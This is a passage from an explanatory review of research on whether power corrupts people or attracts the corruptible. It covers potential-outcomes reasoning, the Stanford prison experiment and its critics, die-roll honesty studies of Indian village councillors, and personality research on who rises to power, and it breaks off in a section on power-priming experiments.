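# Selection and causation in the evidence that power corrupts

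## Why is it hard to tell whether power corrupts?

Powerful people often behave worse than others, and there are two broad explanations. Holding power may change how a person acts, which would be a causal effect. Or people who would act badly anyway may be more likely to want power or to get it, which would be a selection effect. Both can be true at once. Researchers find them hard to separate because they can't observe the same official with and without power at the same moment.

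The causal explanation is usually associated with the English historian Lord Acton. In a letter of 5 April 1887 (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, 1887), he told Mandell Creighton, who was writing a history of the papacy, that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". The two men were arguing about how historians should judge popes and kings. Acton believed Creighton gave rulers the benefit of the doubt. He thought any presumption should be against them, and should be stronger the more power they had.

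*Selecting the Best of Us?* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2020), a study of village councillors in West Bengal, India, compares Acton's saying with another, that politics is the last resort of scoundrels. People generally attribute the second saying to the playwright George Bernard Shaw, perhaps wrongly, since *A Shaw favourite for a witty one-liner* (Wise, 2006) quotes a broadcaster's rule that anyone unsure where a quotation comes from should credit Shaw. On the scoundrels hypothesis, dishonest people go into politics, most likely for personal gain, and holding office makes them little worse. If that is right, newly elected politicians should already be more dishonest than ordinary citizens, and veterans should be about as dishonest as newcomers. If Acton is right, newcomers should be no more dishonest than ordinary citizens, and veterans should be more dishonest than newcomers.

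Acton himself did not hold the Acton hypothesis as Chaudhuri and colleagues interpret it, which is that people who seek office start out no more dishonest than others. In the next sentence of the letter, he wrote that great men are almost always bad men even when they have only influence and no authority, and that one must then "superadd" the corruption that authority brings. He was right to treat the problem as a sum of the badness that exists without authority and the corruption that authority adds.

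### Power, corruption and selection

In their research review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others who cannot do the same in return. Discretion is freedom to act, and the means can be rewards, punishments, expertise or charisma. This definition covers both a prime minister and a student in a laboratory experiment who controls another student's pay. It also covers some of Acton's great men, those who had a large following but no office. Their badness may therefore be an effect of power, so it is not clear evidence of what they were like before they had power.

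Corruption means using power for personal gain against the norms that others expect the holder to follow. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues use much the same definition in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, but they also note the everyday sense of corruption as moral deterioration. The everyday sense presupposes an answer to the causal question, because somebody who was crooked from the start has not deteriorated. Defining corruption by conduct leaves open whether the holder was already crooked before gaining power.

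This definition also has a problem. A person without power cannot misuse it, so only the powerful can be corrupt, and comparing them with the powerless would be pointless. Researchers instead measure related conduct that is open to everyone, such as lying about a private die roll for money. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment by Kröll and Rustagi that gives some reason to trust this substitute. Milkmen in Delhi who cheated more at dice had also put more water in their milk.

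The selection effect is the part of the difference between powerful people and others that existed before the powerful gained power. Some of it is self-selection, because only some people want power and try for it. The economists Caselli and Morelli, for example, argued that less able people give up lower wages when they enter politics, which makes office relatively more attractive to them. The rest is selection by others, where voters, employers or rivals let some kinds of people rise or stay. In Vaishnav's account, Indian voters elect politicians with criminal records because they care whether a candidate can get things done, legally or not. Selection can also favour better candidates. A party that screens its nominees well could produce politicians who are more honest than the public.

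Selection also continues after people take office, which can look like corruption by power. Suppose that 45 of 100 new officials abuse their position and 55 do not. Ten of the honest ones quit in disgust after a term and everyone else stays. The rate of abuse among those who remain is now 45 in 90, or 50%, although nobody has changed. If voters instead removed the abusive officials, veterans would look better than newcomers even if office had made each of them somewhat worse. Chaudhuri and colleagues caution that they compared new councillors with a different group of experienced ones and did not follow the same people over time, so their design is open to this problem.

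The remedies also differ. If bad people seek power, a society should closely examine how it recruits and what it offers candidates. If power makes people bad, limits on discretion or time in office will help more than better recruitment.

### Splitting the observed gap

*Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter by Cunningham, explains the usual notation for such problems, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y1 is how the person would behave with power, and Y0 is how the same person would behave without it. The causal effect of power on that person is Y1 − Y0. D equals 1 for people who hold power and 0 for people who do not. A researcher sees Y1 when D = 1 and Y0 when D = 0, but never both for the same person.

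Write E[ ] for an average and a vertical bar for "among". The observed gap between holders and others is E[Y1|D=1] − E[Y0|D=0]. Now subtract and add the same quantity, E[Y0|D=1], which is how the holders would have behaved without power. Regrouping gives:

E[Y|D=1] − E[Y|D=0] = E[Y1 − Y0|D=1] + (E[Y0|D=1] − E[Y0|D=0])

The observed gap equals the effect on seekers plus the selection effect. This is arithmetic and assumes nothing about human nature. But E[Y0|D=1] appears in both parts, with opposite signs, and nobody can observe it. Changing the guess about its value changes how the gap is divided between the two parts but not the total.

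In this invented example, seekers make up 20% of a population. All of them hold power, and nobody else does. The figures are the rates at which people abuse others' trust.

| Group | Without power | With power | Effect of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers (20%) | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Non-seekers (80%) | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

An observer sees powerful people abusing trust at a rate of 45% and the rest at 10%, a gap of 35 points. Selection accounts for 20 of those points, because people who seek power would have abused trust at a rate of 30%, compared with 10% for the rest, even if nobody had held power. The other 15 points are the effect of power on the seekers.

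The same observer would see the same 45% and 10% if Acton were wholly right, with seekers starting at 10% and power adding 35 points, or if Shaw were wholly right, with seekers at 45% whether or not they held power. More data of the same kind would make the two percentages more precise but would not help distinguish these explanations.

In the example, power would worsen seekers by 15 points and non-seekers by only 5, and the average effect over the whole population is 7 (a fifth of 15 plus four fifths of 5). So "how much does power corrupt?" has at least three correct answers here, and which one matters depends on who is going to get the power. The effect on seekers is the relevant one for people who compete for power, while the effect on non-seekers is a closer fit for a juror, an heir or an AI system that others put in charge.

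There is reason to expect the two effects to differ. Cunningham describes how people sort themselves into a treatment according to what they expect to gain from it. If those who would profit most from abusing office also want office most, the effect on seekers will be larger. In Sturm and Antonakis's summary, Plato similarly held that those who seek power as an end would be easily corrupted. The novelist Frank Herbert wrote that power does not corrupt but is "magnetic to the corruptible". Herbert meant this as a rival to Acton's claim, but it partly agrees with Acton, because a corruptible person is someone whom power would corrupt. Herbert's claim therefore implies that power has a causal effect, concentrated among the people who seek it. The effect on seekers could also be smaller, because those who already behave badly have less room to get worse.

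In real cases, more people seek power than get it. The formula then gives the effect of power on those who won it. The selection effect has two parts: the difference between people who seek power and people who don't, and the difference between winners and losers. Comparing winners only with losing candidates removes the first part but not the second.

Selection can even reverse the sign of an observed effect. In Cunningham's example, a doctor knows how a ventilator would affect each of ten Covid patients and ventilates the five who would benefit. They gain 4.4 years of life on average, but still live 0.4 years less than the other five, because without ventilators they would have lived 4.8 years less. Selection could similarly hide a corrupting effect of power. If the public abused trust at a rate of 10%, an appointments board chose only people who would do so at a rate of 5%, and office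 doubled their rate, the officeholders would match the public and power would appear to have no effect.

### What assigning power by chance achieves

Random assignment means deciding by chance, such as a coin flip, who gets power. Those who get power and those who don't are then alike on average beforehand, including in their honesty, their ambition, and how strongly power would affect them. Without power, the two groups would have the same average outcome (E[Y0|D=1] = E[Y0|D=0]), so the selection effect is zero and the observed gap is a causal effect. Cunningham illustrates this with 100,000 simulated patients, for whom the true average benefit of a ventilator is 0.59 years. The raw difference between the groups is 0.24 years when the doctor picks the patients who stand to gain, and 0.56 years when the doctor ignores who stands to gain.

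The usual alternative is to compare powerful and powerless people who match on age, education, income and so on. This works only if they also match on everything else relevant, including the desire to dominate others, which the census doesn't measure. DiNardo and Lee (2010), in *Program Evaluation and Research Designs*, warn that adding more controls to such an analysis can make the selection problem worse.

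Assigning power at random removes the selection effect, but the measured effect still depends on who takes part. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets power across the whole invented population. The powerful half abuses trust at a rate of 21% and the other half at 14%, so the average effect of power in this population is 7 percentage points. If only power-seekers take part, the gap is 15 points, and if only non-seekers do, it is 5. All three experiments would be sound, but a reader who thought they measured the same thing would think their results contradicted one another.

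Cunningham sets out two further conditions in an earlier version of the chapter, *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* in *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*. Everyone who gets the treatment should get the same dose, and one person's treatment should not alter another person's outcome. Both are easy to overlook when the treatment is power, which varies widely in amount and is always held over somebody. If the comparison group consists of the leader's own subordinates, the experiment compares having power with being under it, and the subordinates' resentment may account for part of the difference between the groups. People can also turn power down, in which case chance decides only who is offered it.

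### New opportunities or a changed person

Even clear evidence that power causes corrupt behaviour does not show whether power also changes a person's disposition, meaning their values, traits or moral judgement. Power may only have an opportunity effect, where new options change the person's behaviour but not their values. For example, a clerk who gains the right to sign contracts might take a kickback, and would have taken one last year if anyone had offered. If power changed the clerk's disposition instead, the clerk would have refused last year but now feels entitled to the money.

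A small model by Bendahan and colleagues helps to make the distinction exact, although they built it to explain why powerful leaders break norms. A leader chooses an amount x to take, up to some maximum. Each unit brings the leader a gain of l and costs the followers more than l, so the group as a whole loses. A social norm n marks the most that others accept as justified. Every unit beyond n causes the leader some discomfort, written here as c(p), where p is the leader's power. With L for what the leader has at the start, the leader's satisfaction is:

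U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max[x − n, 0]

The leader breaks the norm only if the maximum she can take is above n and the gain l exceeds her discomfort c(p). Suppose l is 5. A leader whose discomfort is 3 follows the norm as long as she can take no more than n. If the maximum rises, she takes all of it. This is an opportunity effect, because her discomfort is still 3. A leader whose discomfort is 8 follows the norm even when the maximum rises. If holding power lowers her discomfort to 4, she also takes everything, but because she has changed. Bendahan and colleagues assume that c(p) falls as power grows, citing psychological studies in which powerful people paid less attention to those below them. A lower risk of punishment would count as an opportunity effect, since it can matter without any change in a person's values.

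According to a popular saying, power does not corrupt, it only "reveals". Parul Verma argues for this view in *The Psychology of Political Power*, on the Blog of the APA, and quotes Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson. Caro reasons that a man who is still seeking power has to conceal what he wants, but can stop once he has it. This is an opportunity effect, and it is causal because without power the same man would have kept concealing what he wanted, and the people he mistreated would have been better off. So even if power only reveals a person's disposition and does not change it, power still has a causal effect on how that person behaves.

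Verma goes further and holds that power never changes anyone. Verma's main historical case is the emperor Caligula, who governed Rome well for seven months and then turned murderous. Verma takes the good months as proof that power had not corrupted him, but they fit gradual corruption at least as well. If every later crime is traced to a hidden earlier disposition, no later crime can count as evidence against the theory. Verma also cites the experiments of Bendahan and colleagues, but they found that honesty did not protect leaders from the corrupting effect of power. Sturm and Antonakis allow for both selection and causation, which seems the safer starting point.

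To tell the mechanisms apart, a researcher can give powerful people a task in which their power gives them no extra options, or test them again after they have lost that power. Misconduct that comes only from opportunity should disappear in both cases. Caro's remark suggests a problem for studies that follow people into office. If ambitious people hide their dispositions on the way up, their earlier good behaviour is partly an act, and a study may mistake the end of the act for a change of character.

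### What each design can estimate

Few researchers can assign real power at random, so much of the evidence comes from situations that approximate a lottery. In the close-election design, researchers compare candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost, as if chance had decided between them. This is a regression discontinuity design, which DiNardo and Lee describe as a close "cousin" of the randomised experiment. The resemblance depends on candidates being unable to control their vote share precisely, because if they can, the narrow winners may be the candidates who were better at cheating.

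DiNardo and Lee distinguish designs in which the researcher knows how people came to be in each group from designs in which people mostly select themselves. Studies of promotion are generally of the second kind. DiNardo and Lee also distinguish estimating what a treatment did to the people who received it from predicting what it would do to others. A study of narrow election winners estimates the effect of winning on those winners, and applying that estimate to people who never ran for office requires a further assumption.

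| Design | Comparison | What researchers can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Power holders with everyone else | Effect on seekers and selection effect, added together |
| Entry | People chosen for office, before they start, with the public | Selection effect |
| Seniority | Veterans with newcomers | Effect of time in office, mixed with selective survival |
| Random assignment in an experiment | Participants with and without power | Average effect among those who took part; separate effects on seekers and non-seekers if the researchers recorded who wanted power |
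| Lottery among applicants | Applicants who won the draw with those who lost | Effect on seekers |
| Close election | Narrow winners with narrow losers | Effect on seekers, for candidates likely to be in a close race |
| Promotion | The same people before and after, alongside colleagues who stayed put | Effect on those promoted, if both groups would otherwise have changed alike |

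## Do people who seek power differ from others beforehand?

To measure the selection effect, a researcher has to test people before they have power. In the best-known experiment on power, Philip Zimbardo gave power to students at random and watched what they did with it. He was not trying to measure the selection effect, but the students had all volunteered, and psychologists still disagree about how much that matters.

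### Who answered the Stanford advertisement

In August 1971 Zimbardo's team built a mock prison in the basement of Stanford University's psychology department. They had advertised in a newspaper for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day, and 75 men responded. The team asked them about their mental health and any antisocial behaviour, chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. They planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become cruel and some prisoners were severely distressed. One guard, whom the prisoners nicknamed "John Wayne", made them simulate sodomy while the other guards on his shift laughed. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful situation can lead good people to do evil.

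In 1989 the psychologist Ervin Staub suggested that the volunteers' own characteristics might have contributed to the hostility in the Stanford prison experiment. He had noticed that young men disposed to cruelty often chose to join groups such as the Nazi SS. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland tested his suggestion in 2004 and published the results in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007).

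They placed two advertisements in university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee. One copied Zimbardo's wording almost exactly, but offered $70 a day to allow for inflation. The other left out the words "of prison life". As Zimbardo's team had done, Carnahan and McFarland screened out applicants with a history of mental illness, crime or repeated fighting and stealing. This left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the plain one, who all completed questionnaires on seven traits. Carnahan and McFarland, in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, an earlier manuscript of the study, report these average answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

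| Trait | Prison-study volunteers | Plain-study volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.20 | 2.52 |
| Social dominance (wanting some groups to dominate others) | 2.57 | 2.04 |
| Narcissism | 3.67 | 3.29 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to lie to and manipulate people) | 2.99 | 2.71 |
| Authoritarianism | 2.67 | 2.41 |
| Empathy | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| Altruism | 2.45 | 2.57 |

All seven differences were in the direction Carnahan and McFarland had predicted, but those for authoritarianism, empathy and altruism are weak. They reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The prison volunteers were not extreme, since most of their average scores were near the middle of the scale. When Carnahan and McFarland used the seven scores to guess which advertisement each man had answered, they guessed wrong for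 14 of the 30 prison volunteers.

Carnahan and McFarland checked whether the applicants had only tried to look suitable for a prison study. They asked other students to answer the questionnaire as if they were applying for one study or the other. The two groups' answers didn't differ on any of the seven traits, which makes this explanation less likely.

### What self-selection can and cannot explain

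Zimbardo's guards were cruel, but self-selection cannot by itself explain why they behaved differently from the prisoners. Both groups had answered the same advertisement and were randomly assigned their roles. If the advertisement attracted aggressive men, about as many of them should have become prisoners as guards.

Self-selection does limit whom the Stanford result covers. Any effect of the guard's role is an average for men who answer advertisements for prison studies, and it may be larger or smaller for other people. *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, a 2023 article, likewise treats the advertisement finding as a reason to doubt how far the result generalises.

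With only 24 participants, chance could still have put more of the aggressive men among the guards, but the scores Zimbardo's team collected at the time show no sign of this. On a standard authoritarianism scale, the guards averaged 4.36 and the prisoners 4.78. Both averages are well above the 3.78 that the scale's developers had found among 2,099 people, and the prisoners' average is close to the 4.73 of a sample of real inmates at San Quentin, a California state prison. This suggests that the 1971 volunteers were unusual too, although Carnahan and McFarland accept that a study done in 2004 cannot establish why people volunteered for one in 1971.

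Personality and power may also have worked together. Groups often push their members further in the direction they already lean, and Carnahan and McFarland suggest that small differences in aggression could grow inside a mock prison until only the self-selected volunteers became cruel. Power would then cause cruelty, but mostly in people who were more aggressive to begin with. Carnahan and McFarland could not test this, because they collected applications but never ran a prison.

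The advertisement study is also weaker evidence about people who seek power than it first appears. The advertisement didn't offer anyone authority, and Zimbardo wrote in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, his 2018 reply to critics, that none of the participants wanted to be a guard. Carnahan and McFarland asked 42 male students how most people picture prisoners, guards and average men. The students thought that people see both prisoners and guards as more aggressive, manipulative and dominating than the average man. So the words "prison life" may have appealed to dominating men who felt at home in a harsh setting, even if they expected to be prisoners. Such men wouldn't necessarily compete for power over others.

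### How the experimenters coached the guards

Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, found in the archive of Zimbardo's prison experiment that the experimenters had directly encouraged the guards to act tough. This is hard to reconcile with the team's original claim that the guards' aggression was a natural consequence of wearing the uniform and having the power that went with it. Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear and a feeling that the system, the guards and Zimbardo himself controlled the prisoners' lives. The student who played the warden later took aside a guard who was holding back and told him that every guard had to be a "tough guard". *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on how social psychologists have retold their classic studies, adds that the coaching covered details such as blindfolds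 and strip searches.

The French author Thibault Le Texier makes the strongest criticism of the Stanford Prison Experiment in his book *Investigating the Stanford Prison Experiment: History of a Lie*. Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025) quotes him as saying that he was enthusiastic about the experiment at first and became indignant as he found evidence of manipulation.

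Two later prison simulations also suggest that coaching mattered. In Australia in 1979, Lovibond and colleagues told different groups of guards to take an authoritarian, democratic or participatory approach. Haslam and colleagues report that only the authoritarian instructions led to behaviour like that at Stanford. In the televised BBC Prison Study, Haslam and Reicher banned violence but gave the guards no other instructions about how to behave. Those guards showed no inclination to be cruel, and the prisoners eventually dominated them.

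Zimbardo replied that he didn't accept the BBC study as a replication, because its participants knew their families and colleagues would watch them on national television. He counted the Australian experiment in his favour, because Lovibond and colleagues had attributed the hostility to the prison regime rather than to the participants' personalities. Both readings of that experiment can be right, since the regime consisted largely of the experimenters' instructions to the guards.

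Zimbardo also denied that coaching explained the cruelty in his own prison. His team had banned physical force and never asked for brutality, and no guard acted dominantly in the first two shifts, before the prisoners rebelled. After that, one or two guards on each shift became steadily meaner, while others stayed even-tempered or were kind. He took this variety as evidence that the cruel guards acted on their own initiative. This is a fair answer to the claim that the guards were only following orders, but it also weakens his main conclusion. Because men with the same role and much the same encouragement behaved so differently, the role alone did not make them cruel, and differences between the men probably mattered too.

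The two sides eventually issued a joint statement, *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018), which Haslam and Reicher also signed. It still calls both prison studies valid, but describes them as "one-trial demonstration studies rather than traditional experiments". This seems right. The Stanford study compared coached guards with the prisoners they controlled. It had no group of uncoached guards and no group of men who were neither guards nor prisoners, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from power.

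Craig Haney and Zimbardo, who had run the experiment together, replied to the advertisement study in 2009. They accused Carnahan and McFarland of "persistent dispositionalism", a habit of explaining bad behaviour by people's traits however much evidence points to their circumstances. McFarland and Carnahan (2009) responded in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that the experiment, as a model of how situations work, takes too little account of how people choose situations and are chosen for them by others.

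Both kinds of selection were at work at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Carnahan and McFarland point out that the two ringleaders, Charles Graner and Ivan Frederick, had asked to work in the block where the abuse took place, citing their work in prisons at home. Their company commander, who had no such experience, granted the request. Zimbardo had compared the abuse to his own experiment, but unlike his guards, these two men had not been assigned to the role at random.

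### Catching cheats with dice

Public office is a better place to look for a selection effect, because researchers can test people who want a government job, or who have just won an election, before they start. In many of these tests, participants roll a die in private and receive money for reporting high numbers or sixes, and nobody checks what they rolled.

The method depends on knowing what honest reports would look like. Someone who rolls a die 30 times should get five sixes on average, but about one honest person in 50 will get ten or more by luck, so a report of ten sixes doesn't prove that the person lied. In a large group the luck evens out. If 100 people rolled 30 times each and reported honestly, their average would almost certainly lie between 4.4 and 5.6, so a reported average of 8 would show that some of them had lied. The researcher can estimate roughly how much the group cheated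 but can't tell which people did.

Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, gave a dice task to university students in India. Students who appeared to cheat more were more likely to want government jobs. Choosing the most able applicants would not have changed the average level of dishonesty. Hanna and Wang also tested nurses at public hospitals, and those whose dice reports were more suspicious missed work more often, which is some evidence that the task predicts conduct in a real job. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a similar result from Banerjee, Baul and Rosenblat (2015), who found more dishonesty among Indian students preparing for the civil service than among those preparing for private-sector jobs.

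In Denmark, *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse, that students who cheated more were less likely to want to work for the state. These students cared more about money and preferred the private sector, where pay was higher. The paper concluded that raising public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants.

These findings fit together if people choose jobs by what the jobs are worth to them. Where officials can take bribes, a government post is worth more to people willing to take them. Where they can't, the post offers little more than the salary and the satisfaction of the work, so a person who mainly wants money will go elsewhere. India and Denmark differ in many other ways, though, so comparing the two can't confirm this explanation. The students also only stated a preference. Many will never get a government job, and many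 of those jobs give little power over anyone.

### Newly elected councillors in West Bengal

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested people who had actually won power, as members of village councils. These councils decide who benefits from anti-poverty programmes and look after roads and other local services, and members receive a stipend of 1,000 rupees a month. Elections took place in 2018, but political violence and disputes over the polls delayed the results until September, and the new councils took over in October. In between, the researchers ran sessions with 195 people who had won a seat for the first time and had not yet attended even an induction session.

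The comparison groups were 205 experienced councillors, of whom 161 were leaving and 44 had won re-election, and 100 citizens from the same area with no political experience or obvious political connections. Everyone rolled a die 30 times in private and earned five rupees for each six they reported.

| Group | People | Average number of sixes reported | Estimated share of other rolls passed off as sixes |
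|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | – | 5.0 | 0% |
| Newly elected councillors | 195 | 7.7 | 11% |
| Experienced councillors | 205 | 8.5 | 14% |
| Citizens | 100 | 10.2 | 21% |

The last column follows from the averages, assuming that nobody reported fewer sixes than they rolled. About 25 of every 30 rolls should not be sixes, and the citizens reported 5.2 more sixes than expected, about a fifth of 25.

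All three groups cheated, but the newcomers cheated least, which is the opposite of what the scoundrels hypothesis predicts. The difference of 2.5 sixes between them and the citizens is far too large to be due to chance. The newcomers also behaved better in some of the other tasks. They returned 43% of the money a partner trusted them with, compared with 38% among citizens, and 62% of them contributed to a common fund, compared with 50% of citizens.

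There are other possible reasons for the newcomers' honesty. They owned nearly twice as much land as the citizens on average, so five rupees may have tempted them less. The difference in honesty remained after statistical adjustment for land, education and many other characteristics, but it became only marginally significant when Chaudhuri and colleagues compared people within the same sub-district. Fieldworkers also usually contacted councillors through the head of the council or the local administration and met them in the council office, whereas they usually met citizens at home or in their shops. A politician about to take office may behave more honestly in that office, even when nobody can see the die.

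*Politicians, institutional incentives, and citizen welfare*, a later experiment by Banerjee, Iversen and colleagues with village politicians in India, supports some caution. It used a version of the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to split a sum of money with someone else. Deciders had an excuse for giving nothing. Four times out of five, chance overrode their decision and gave everything to one of the two players, so someone who received nothing couldn't tell whether to blame the other player or bad luck. When the players never met, 87% of politicians and 93% of other villagers gave nothing, but the difference was not significant.

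Politicians and other villagers differed only when the conditions changed. When players greeted each other first and the decider had to make a promise, politicians gave about 50% of the money and other villagers about 31%. When players greeted each other without promises and chance intervened only one time in ten, so that a selfish choice was hard to hide, politicians gave 39% and other villagers 55%. Which group gave more therefore depended on the situation, and West Bengal's newcomers might not do better than ordinary citizens on every test of character.

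### Were the experienced councillors worse?

Chaudhuri and colleagues also conclude that the newcomers' idealism wears off, but the evidence for this is thinner. Experienced councillors reported an average of 0.8 more sixes than newcomers. This difference is not significant in a standard comparison of averages, but it is significant in a test based on ranks. It is also significant after adjustment for age, sex, education and other characteristics, which raises it to about 1.1 sixes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the games that measured generosity and trust. The experienced councillors were still more honest than the public, reporting fewer sixes.

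Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues (2021), in *Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty*, analysed the same councillors again by gender. New and experienced men both reported an average of 7.9 sixes, while new women reported 7.5 and experienced women 9.2. After adjustment, experienced women reported 2.3 more sixes than new women, a statistically significant difference. The adjusted difference among men was 1.0 and not significant. On this evidence, only the women became less honest with time in office.

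But a significant result for women and an insignificant one for men don't establish that the sexes differ. That requires comparing the two differences directly. The women's difference is larger by 1.3 sixes, with a standard error of 1.0, so chance could easily account for the gap. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this comparison significant in their text, but the figures in their table don't support that.

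They suggest that women become more willing to take risks in office. In a gamble, women new to office staked about 9 percentage points less than new men, while experienced women staked about as much as experienced men. Greater willingness to take risks could plausibly explain many kinds of corruption, but it does not explain the dice task well, because nobody could catch a participant who lied about a private roll. Earlier research they cite on village councils elsewhere in India seems to show the opposite pattern. Afridi, Iversen and Sharan found more administrative lapses and more leakage of public money under women council heads than under men, but only in the women's first year.

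Councillors' stated views on corruption were a poor predictor of their behaviour. In the 2021 analysis, experienced men were 9 to 17 percentage points more likely than new men to condemn bribes and jobs for relatives, depending on the question, but they were no more honest with the die. Experienced women also tended to disapprove more than new women, but they cheated more.

Even a large and certain difference between the newcomers and the veterans would be weak evidence that office had changed anyone, because the two groups are different people. Most of the veterans were leaving office, including some who had lost and some who had not stood again. People leaving politics have less reputation to protect, so they may cheat more freely even if their values have not changed.

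The two groups had also entered politics at different times. Among the newcomers, 93% belonged to the party that governed the state, compared with 71% of the experienced councillors. The newcomers were six years younger on average, and 57% of them were women, compared with 44%. A researcher can adjust for party, age and sex, but not for how honest the experienced councillors were when they first won office, because they did not do the die task then. If they would already have reported 8.5 sixes, office had no effect on their reports, but if they would have reported 6.5, it added two sixes, more than twice what the comparison with newcomers suggests. Testing the same people before and after a term would show which of these is closer to the truth, although the researcher would still have to separate the effect of office from other changes in their lives during those years.

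### Who lets people rise

The people others select may differ from those who put themselves forward. Sweden has unusually good records on this because the army tested young men at 18, long before most of them could hold office. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* that men who later became municipal politicians had scored higher than other citizens on cognitive ability and leadership, and that future members of parliament had scored higher still. In West Bengal, the new councillors averaged 3.6 correct answers on a reasoning test, compared with 4.5 for ordinary citizens. But they were more honest in a dice game, so an electoral system can select well on one quality and badly on another.

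Dishonest politicians may be more likely to win re-election. Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, asked 816 Spanish mayors to toss a coin in private to see whether they would receive a report they wanted. Far more than half said they had won, and those who said so were more likely to win the next election. Some of them really had won the toss, but that should make the link between lying and re-election look weaker than it is. Whatever makes a mayor willing to lie probably also helps in a campaign, since lying about a coin is unlikely to have won votes in itself. Spain's veteran mayors could then seem corrupted by office simply because dishonest mayors are re-elected more often.

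In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured people's personalities before they entered the labour market and asked about 14 years later how much power they had in their organisations. Because the personality test came first, the power people later gained could not have caused their scores. Extraverts had gained more power than others, but disagreeable people had not, although many people believe that selfish and aggressive colleagues get ahead.

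Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people behaved more dominantly, which helped them to gain power, but were also less generous and less helpful, which held them back. These effects cancelled out, so on average organisations neither favoured disagreeable people nor kept them out of power. The effects might not cancel out where one counts for more, for instance where people can appoint themselves and don't need their colleagues' goodwill.

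Narcissists seem slightly more likely to become leaders. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined the results of many earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.16 between the two, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in who becomes a leader. The correlation largely disappeared once they took extraversion into account, which suggests that groups choose narcissists because they are outgoing and confident. Other people rated narcissistic leaders, on average, no better at leading than other leaders.

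In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) did the same for psychopathy, which involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. Across 92 samples, people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. These correlations are too weak to support the popular idea that psychopaths run most organisations. When a study measures personality and leadership at the same time, some of the narcissism or callousness may result from having power, which is why it is so useful that Anderson and colleagues waited a long time between measuring personality and measuring power.

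Whether selection makes the powerful better or worse than other people therefore depends on the institution, including how much it pays. Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect that West Bengal's councils attract honest newcomers partly because they pay so little, and partly because the rotation of reserved seats often prevents councillors from standing again. But Gagliarducci and Nannicini found that higher pay in Italian towns attracted more competent politicians, who ran local government more efficiently. A town that raises its mayor's salary might get someone more able but less honest. Researchers therefore cannot simply measure a selection effect in one institution and subtract it from the gap between powerful and other people in another.

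## What happens when power is assigned at random in an experiment?

In an experiment, researchers can assign power at random, which removes the selection effect. The best evidence comes from games in which students control other students' pay. Students randomly given more control tend to take more for themselves at the others' expense. This is a causal effect of power, but it does not show that power changed their values, because the extra control also changed how much they could gain and how much each of the others would lose.

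### Kipnis's managers

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis published an experiment, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in which 28 business students managed workers from a distance in a simulated job. Half the students could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer the worker elsewhere, while the other half could only use persuasion.

According to MacLellan's summary in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), the managers with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. The managers without powers used persuasion every time, but they had no alternative, so this difference shows only that people use the methods available to them.

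Managers with powers rated their workers lower than managers without powers did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower they rated that worker. 35% of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79% of the managers without powers. They were also much less likely to think that the worker had been self-motivated. This looks like a change of outlook, but it could be a reasonable inference, because a manager who has just offered a worker more money has some reason to think the worker is working for the money.

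Other experiments have not found that power makes people look down on or overlook those below them. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, assigned people to a high-power or low-power role in an email exchange. Those in the high-power role were better at telling the others apart as individuals. They lost some of this advantage when their task directed their attention to the organisation's needs. Kipnis's managers had such a task, since their job was to get work out of people.

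MacLellan asked specialists whether anyone had repeated Kipnis's experiment, and none knew of a published attempt. In MacLellan's own pilot, managers with powers used them in one of 16 attempts to influence a worker. The pilot is too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but Kipnis's experiment was small too.

### Remembering power and having it

Many later experiments used priming, which is meant to put people in a powerful frame of mind without giving them any power. In the most common method, the recall task, some participants write about a time when they had power over someone. Others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about an ordinary day. According to *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021), 54% of the manipulations of power in 399 experiments up to 2015 used priming of some kind.

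Sturm and Antonakis had already criticised this method for inviting demand effects, in which participants work out what the researcher expects and behave accordingly. Someone who has just written about being in charge, and is then asked how much risk they like to take, may guess what the study is about and describe how they think powerful people behave. Participants also recall different kinds of power, such as power over a younger brother or a sales team, and the researcher cannot control which.

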